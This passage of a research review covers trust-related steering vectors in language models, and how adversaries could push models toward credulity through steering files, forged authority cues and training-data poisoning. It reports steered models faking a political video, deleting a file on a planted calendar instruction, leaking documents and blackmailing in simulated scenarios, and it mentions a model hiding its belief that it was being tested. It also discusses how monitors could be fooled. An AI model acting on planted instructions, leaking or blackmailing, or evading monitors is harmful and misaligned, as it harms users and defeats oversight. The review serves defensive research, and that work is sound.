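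The passages in these sets normally contain the right answer, so these gains don't measure skepticism. The gates may have helped the model read better or write its answers in the expected format. When Li and colleagues rewarded only the format, Qwen3-1.7B still rose to 65.2, more than half of the full improvement.

They also examined conflicts in which either the passage or the model's memory was wrong. In Qwen3-8B, the gates' values distinguished the two situations with a score of 0.832, well above chance. The untrained gates scored 0.500, but that comparison is uninformative because they all equal 1 and can't distinguish anything. The researchers also found that the unmodified model has neurons that respond differently in the two situations, mostly in its late layers. After training, the gates were furthest from 1 in the layers with many such neurons.

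The gates may be detecting how well the model knows the answer rather than the quality of the source. In each of these cases, the model's memory conflicted with the passage and exactly one of the two was right, so a gate could separate the two kinds of conflict without using anything about the passage. Confidence in memory is a legitimate reason to doubt a document, as Bayes' rule implies, and a gate that used it would be better than a fixed vector. Averaged over the two kinds of conflict, the method matched or beat its strongest competitor, although the average could hide a gain on one and a loss on the other. But a gate that relies on confidence in memory would not help when the model has no memory of the subject and has to judge the source.

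For that, the intervention would have to depend on something like the authority coordinate that Shih and colleagues found. One simple possibility is to stretch the coordinate c around a midpoint m between trusted and distrusted sources:

c′ = c + k(c − m).

If m is 0 and k is 1, a reputable source at 2 moves to 4 and a doubtful one at −1 moves to −2, so the gap grows from 3 to 6. Adding a fixed vector would leave the gap at 3, and setting the coordinate to a fixed value would eliminate the gap. Stretching keeps the order of sources on this coordinate, but it gives authority more weight relative to other influences on the answer, such as repetition or fluent wording.

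None of these studies tried stretching. It should help when a model ranks its sources well but gives the ranking too little weight. However, it would also magnify any mistakes in the ranking, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mildly favorable rating of the Daily Mail. Stretching also requires a coordinate that separates good evidence from bad. Pradhan and Goley found no general direction for impossible statistics in the models they examined, so this kind of gate would have no such direction to use in those models.

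## How could an adversary push the same lever toward credulity?

Lasnier and colleagues trained vectors that lower a model's trust, and reversing the vectors' sign raises it. An adversary might want a model to accept a forged document or carry out a planted instruction, and their options depend mostly on their access. A few people can edit a model's activations or weights. Others might supply a modified model, or a file of steering vectors, for someone else to install. Many more can only put text where a model will read it, and some may be able to put text where developers collect training data.

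### Raising trust from the inside

Lasnier and colleagues tested strengths of +1 and +2 on the same six models and benchmarks they had used when lowering trust. The table gives percentages. The leak rates come from a simulated workplace in which an outsider asks the model for confidential documents, and are averaged over four versions of the scenario with 25 runs each.

| Model | Harmful tasks, unsteered | Harmful tasks, +2 | Injections, unsteered | Injections, +1 | Injections, +2 | Leaks, unsteered | Leaks, +2 |
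|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.6 | 34.5 | 14.3 | 16.2 | 9.3 | 54 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29.5 | 36.1 | 33.6 | 42.0 | 37.4 | 66 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.4 | 47.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 32 | 88 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.5 | 42.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 43 | 100 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.4 | 21.0 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 16 | 11 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.9 | 22.9 | 11.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 9 | 89 |

Scores on harmful tasks rose in all six models, although the rise in Llama-3.1-8B was within the margin of error. Llama-3.1-70B changed most, refusing 45 percent of harmful requests without steering and 6 percent at +2. When a user asked Qwen3.5-27B to fake a video of a politician and post it as genuine, the model refused without steering, but at +2 it made the video and posted it as "authentic footage".

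Steering had less effect on injections. At +2, they succeeded more often in three models and less often in the other three. The steering also raised trust in the user, which may have kept some models on the user's task, but nobody has tested this explanation.

In one case, a user asked Qwen3.5-27B who was invited to an event, and the calendar entry contained a planted instruction to delete a file. Without steering, the model answered the question and did nothing else. With steering at +2, it wrote that the user had asked only about the participants, then deleted the file anyway. The model had identified the instruction as out of place, so the steering seems to have made it more likely to follow instructions rather than easier to fool.

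Leaks rose in every model except OLMo-3-7B. Blackmail showed no consistent rise. Only Qwen3.5-27B blackmailed often, in an average of 73 percent of runs without steering, 83 percent at +1 and 47 percent at +2. The increase at +1 could be chance, since each version of the scenario had only 25 runs. An outsider asks for the documents but nobody asks for blackmail, so Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the vectors mainly affect whether a model does what others ask. That fits the results, but it also means these benchmarks provide little evidence about whether a steered model believes more false claims.

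Anyone who can add vectors to a running model can already do worse than make it too trusting. Lasnier and colleagues point out that the same access is enough to remove a model's refusals altogether, as earlier work had shown. A trust direction therefore adds little for someone misusing their own copy of an open model.

### A model or steering file from someone else

The danger is greater when one person changes the model and another relies on it. A company might download a modified open model, or a file of steering vectors advertised as protection against prompt injections. Lasnier and colleagues call their direction an attack surface, but neither their paper nor the other studies of these directions document such an attack, so it remains conjecture.

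Ordinary acceptance tests could well miss such a change. At +2, scores on harmless tasks rose slightly in all six models, for example from 41.7 to 48.5 percent in OLMo-3.1-32B. At +1, scores on general tests of ability barely changed. A company that tested only whether the model was useful might conclude that it had improved.

A protective steering file can also differ from a harmful one by only a minus sign, so an honest mistake could reverse the protection. To catch either problem, the company would have to test the installed model on planted instructions and false claims and compare the results with the original model's. Lasnier and colleagues added their vectors while the model ran, and it is unknown whether building the effect into the weights would work as cleanly.

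### Text that only looks trustworthy

Outsiders can't edit the activations of a closed model such as Claude or GPT, but they can often choose some of the text it reads, and that may be enough. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, firm wording made Qwen2.5-7B follow a false claim 90 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for adding the authority vector to a rumor. On this task, an attacker who could choose the wording would have gained nothing from access to the activations.

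The other cues that move these representations are just as easy to fake. In Pradhan and Goley's threads, an analyst's message gained influence by describing a plausible method, including with closed models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. A forger can describe such a method too, and can also imitate a user's style, which Ye and colleagues linked to higher compliance with planted requests.

A publisher's identity is a strong cue of credibility, and a picture of its masthead may be enough to supply it. Liao and Cao gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B poorly sourced articles under reputable mastheads and asked whether the source was credible, and the model still answered "Yes". They warn that an adversary could use a reputable masthead to pass off weak content as credible.

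The most useful cue for a forger varies by model. Liao and Cao also compared other cues with the article's sourcing, again as a ratio of their effects. In three sizes of InternVL3, from 2 to 14 billion parameters, the ratio for the web address rose from 0.24 to 1.33 to 3.13, while the ratio for page layout fell from 1.12 to 0.78 to 0.21. Relative to sourcing, the page's appearance influenced the larger models less, and its apparent publisher influenced them more. This pattern isn't general, because the ratio for the web address fell from 1.93 to 1.49 between the smaller and larger Qwen models.

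Some models resist at least some of these cues. For example, Gemini-3.1-Pro was almost never swayed by "the verified source" in Kumar and Chopra's tests. But attackers may not be limited to familiar cues. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) found that text alone could reproduce a steering vector's effect almost fully for answering in German and partly for weakening refusals. Akar did not test whether this works for trust.

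### Planting reputations in training data

A model's opinion of a publisher comes from its training data, much of which comes from the open web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that an outsider posts in a public comment section would reach a training set. They did not post anything, but replaced comments in saved copies of web pages and ran the pages through the filters that developers use. Comment sections appeared on 3.4 percent of about 182,000 sampled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 percent of the remaining pages passed the filters. The estimated share of pages is therefore

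0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13 percent. This is a small fraction, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. The estimate treats every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, so login requirements and moderators would lower it.

To test whether such text matters, the team trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included short passages favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. These passages made up between 0.001 and 0.1 percent of the training tokens. The trained models assigned more probability to statements favoring the chosen company, and the effect was roughly the same across model sizes. Later instruction tuning removed much of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of it, while the model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 percent.

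Commercial models are far larger, and the trend suggests they would keep even less. The higher doses in the experiment may also be unrealistic. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, a small part of most web pages, so comments on 0.13 percent of pages would make up much less than 0.13 percent of the tokens.

Graf and colleagues did not test trust in sources, but a preference for one company over another resembles a preference for one publisher over another, so planted praise could plausibly improve an obscure outlet's reputation. An adversary could also earn a good reputation and then exploit it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' toy experiment suggests that a model would absorb some falsehoods from a source with a good record. Nobody has shown that either method works on a commercial model.

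### Making a model reject the truth

An adversary may prefer a model that believes too little. Liao and Cao note that a masthead can also have this effect, since well-sourced articles under disreputable names scored −1.00, a "No". Someone could discredit an accurate report by circulating it under a tabloid's name. Planted training text could do similar damage, because Graf and colleagues' measure compares two companies, so whatever favors one counts against the other.

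Heavy distrust can also make an assistant less useful. Steering Llama-3.1-70B toward distrust at a strength of −2 raised its refusal rate on harmless tasks from 0.8 to 13.3 percent. When Lasnier and colleagues lowered trust in user messages but not in tool outputs, injections succeeded more often against Qwen3.5-9B. An attacker who controls a web page could therefore gain from making the model distrust its user.

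Shih and colleagues' authority direction doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones. Subtracting it made Qwen2.5-7B reject false claims about colors, but the same edit would presumably also make the model reject a true correction to its outdated knowledge.

### Is credulity easier to induce than doubt?

Four studies pushed models both ways. The table shows the size of the push and its effect.

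| Study | Toward credulity | Toward doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Farahani and colleagues | Copying induced at strength 3 | Recall restored at strength 30 |
| Liao and Cao | National Enquirer's score up 1.62 | New York Times's score down 3.63 |
| Shih and colleagues | Context-following from 14 to 76 percent at strength 4 | From 90 to 6 percent at strength 3 |
| Lasnier and colleagues, harmful tasks | Up 9 points at +2 | Down 7 points at −2 |
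| Lasnier and colleagues, leaks | Up 39 points at +2 | Down 31 points at −2 |
| Lasnier and colleagues, injections | Up 1 point at +2 | Down 9 points at −2 |

Farahani and colleagues give the clearest evidence that credulity is easier to induce, but they studied only small models, and their prompt already favored copying. In Gemma, restoring recall also worked best at layer 6, while inducing copying worked best at layer 12. Each layer's vector has its own length, so a tenfold difference in strength need not mean a tenfold difference in the size of the push.

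The outlet scores suggest the opposite, and Liao and Cao infer that models store low credibility more robustly than high credibility. Two different features applied to two different outlets are weak evidence for that. Neither push changed the model's answer, since the score for The New York Times fell only from 6.32 to about 2.7 and the score for the National Enquirer rose only from −4.59 to about −3.0.

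Liao and Cao's small test of page design suggests the reverse, that it is easier to make a page look credible than disreputable. When the layout contradicted a text label in the same image, a broadsheet layout overrode the label in all 6 cases, and a tabloid layout did so in only 2 of 12.

In Shih and colleagues' experiment, doubt was easier to induce than credulity, since a smaller push produced a larger change. Both starting rates left plenty of room to move, so a ceiling can't explain the difference. In a separate run of the same experiment at strength 3, adding the authority vector to rumors raised the logit of the document's answer by 5.96 on average and lowered the logit of the model's remembered answer by 8.17. This suggests that credulity arises largely from weakening the remembered answer, which accounted for more than half of the shift.

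Lasnier and colleagues' comparison is the fairest, because they used the same vectors at equal strengths in both directions. Averaged over the six models, credulity was slightly easier to induce for harmful tasks and leaks, while doubt was much easier to induce for injections. The gap for injections would probably have been even larger, but three of the models already resisted nearly all of them, so their injection success rates had little room to fall.

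There seems to be no general answer, because the result depends on the representation and on the behavior that researchers measure. Strengths can't be compared between studies, because each study uses multiples of its own vector.

### Watching the coordinate

If a direction tracks how much authority a model gives a text, developers could monitor the coordinate along it while the model runs and raise an alarm when the value looks wrong. Shih and colleagues could still use their direction to read authority from a new kind of fact, even though it gave them almost no control over the answers. An alarm might therefore work on subjects where an attacker could do little with the same direction.

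Lasnier and colleagues also trained separate trust vectors for Qwen3.5-9B on English, Chinese, Spanish and French conversations. The cosine similarities between the vectors were 0.56 to 0.64, which suggests that a detector built in one language could partly work in another. But the researchers didn't test the vectors as detectors.

The main difficulty is that such an alarm can't reliably distinguish a convincing forgery from an honest document. Suppose 1 document in 1,000 is forged, and the alarm flags 90 percent of forgeries and 20 percent of honest documents, since many honest documents rightly sound authoritative. For every 1,000 documents, it flags an average of 0.9 forgeries and about 200 honest documents, so only about 1 alarm in 220 is correct.

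An alarm would be more informative if it compared the coordinate with the text's source, which the software already records. It could sound only when the model treats text from an unverified page as highly authoritative. If this reduced false alarms to 1 percent of honest documents and still caught 90 percent of forgeries, about 1 alarm in 12 would be correct. Role probes can similarly flag text that the model represents as the user's but that came from a tool.

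Monitors of this kind are becoming more important because models' outputs and written reasoning are becoming less reliable guides to their thinking. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team is worried about relying on them, since more of the thinking now appears in neither. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already uses monitors based on internal activity in production, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

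In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions helped reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. But training rewards descriptions that make the activation easy to rebuild and doesn't explicitly reward true ones, so a description such as "the model trusts this page" would need independent confirmation.

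A monitor also can't protect against whoever runs the model, because a person who can edit the activations can usually switch the monitor off.

### Checking the source outside the model

Setting trust by channel has an advantage over judging the text, because the software knows which channel a message came through, whatever the message says. Lasnier and colleagues propose trusting a verified user more than a web page, which would make it harder for a page to claim the user's authority. But a verified channel can still carry an attacker's words. In the bank example from AgentDojo, the list of transactions came from the correct tool, but an attacker had planted a request in the description of one transaction. A user can also paste in a forged report without knowing it is forged.

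Software can also check where a document came from before the model sees it. Liao and Cao observe that a masthead in an image is not verifiable evidence of an article's source. A system could retrieve the article from the publisher's own site, or check a digital signature, and pass only the verified publisher's name to the model. Buyers of steering files and modified models can likewise check that the files match what a known developer released. None of these studies tested such checks, but the checks should stop most simple impersonation, and they don't require interpreting activations.

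Provenance doesn't show whether a genuine source is right, so it would not expose an impossible statistic from a real analyst or an error in a reputable newspaper. It also offers little protection for training data, where a planted comment really is on the page it appears to come from. Filtering may not help much there either. Pages with Graf and colleagues' inserted comments passed the filters 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 7.2 percent for pages with the original comments. Some developers use a model to rewrite training text to improve its quality, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survive the rewriting.

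### Should researchers publish these directions?

Lasnier and colleagues have released their steering vectors and argue that anyone with enough access to misuse them could already do greater harm. Liao and Cao say they disclosed their results because deployed models already behave this way and knowing the mechanism makes detection and mitigation possible.

On present evidence, publishing directions for open models probably helps defenders slightly more than attackers. Attackers who can use the directions directly already have stronger methods, and those who can only write text can find persuasive wording by trial and error. Each direction is also specific to one model, and Shih and colleagues' results suggest it may lose most of its effect on a different subject, even in the same model. Defenders gain a way to study the problem and may be able to build alarms from the directions, but no such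 alarm is yet reliable enough to use alone.

A table showing which cues sway which model is probably more useful to a forger than a vector, because someone who can only supply text can still use the table. Buyers need the same table to choose a model and decide what to check, so withholding it would also leave them vulnerable to forgeries.

The case for secrecy is stronger for the exact monitor that protects a deployed system. If attackers could run a copy of it, they could keep rewording a forgery until the model treated it as genuine and the monitor did not flag it.
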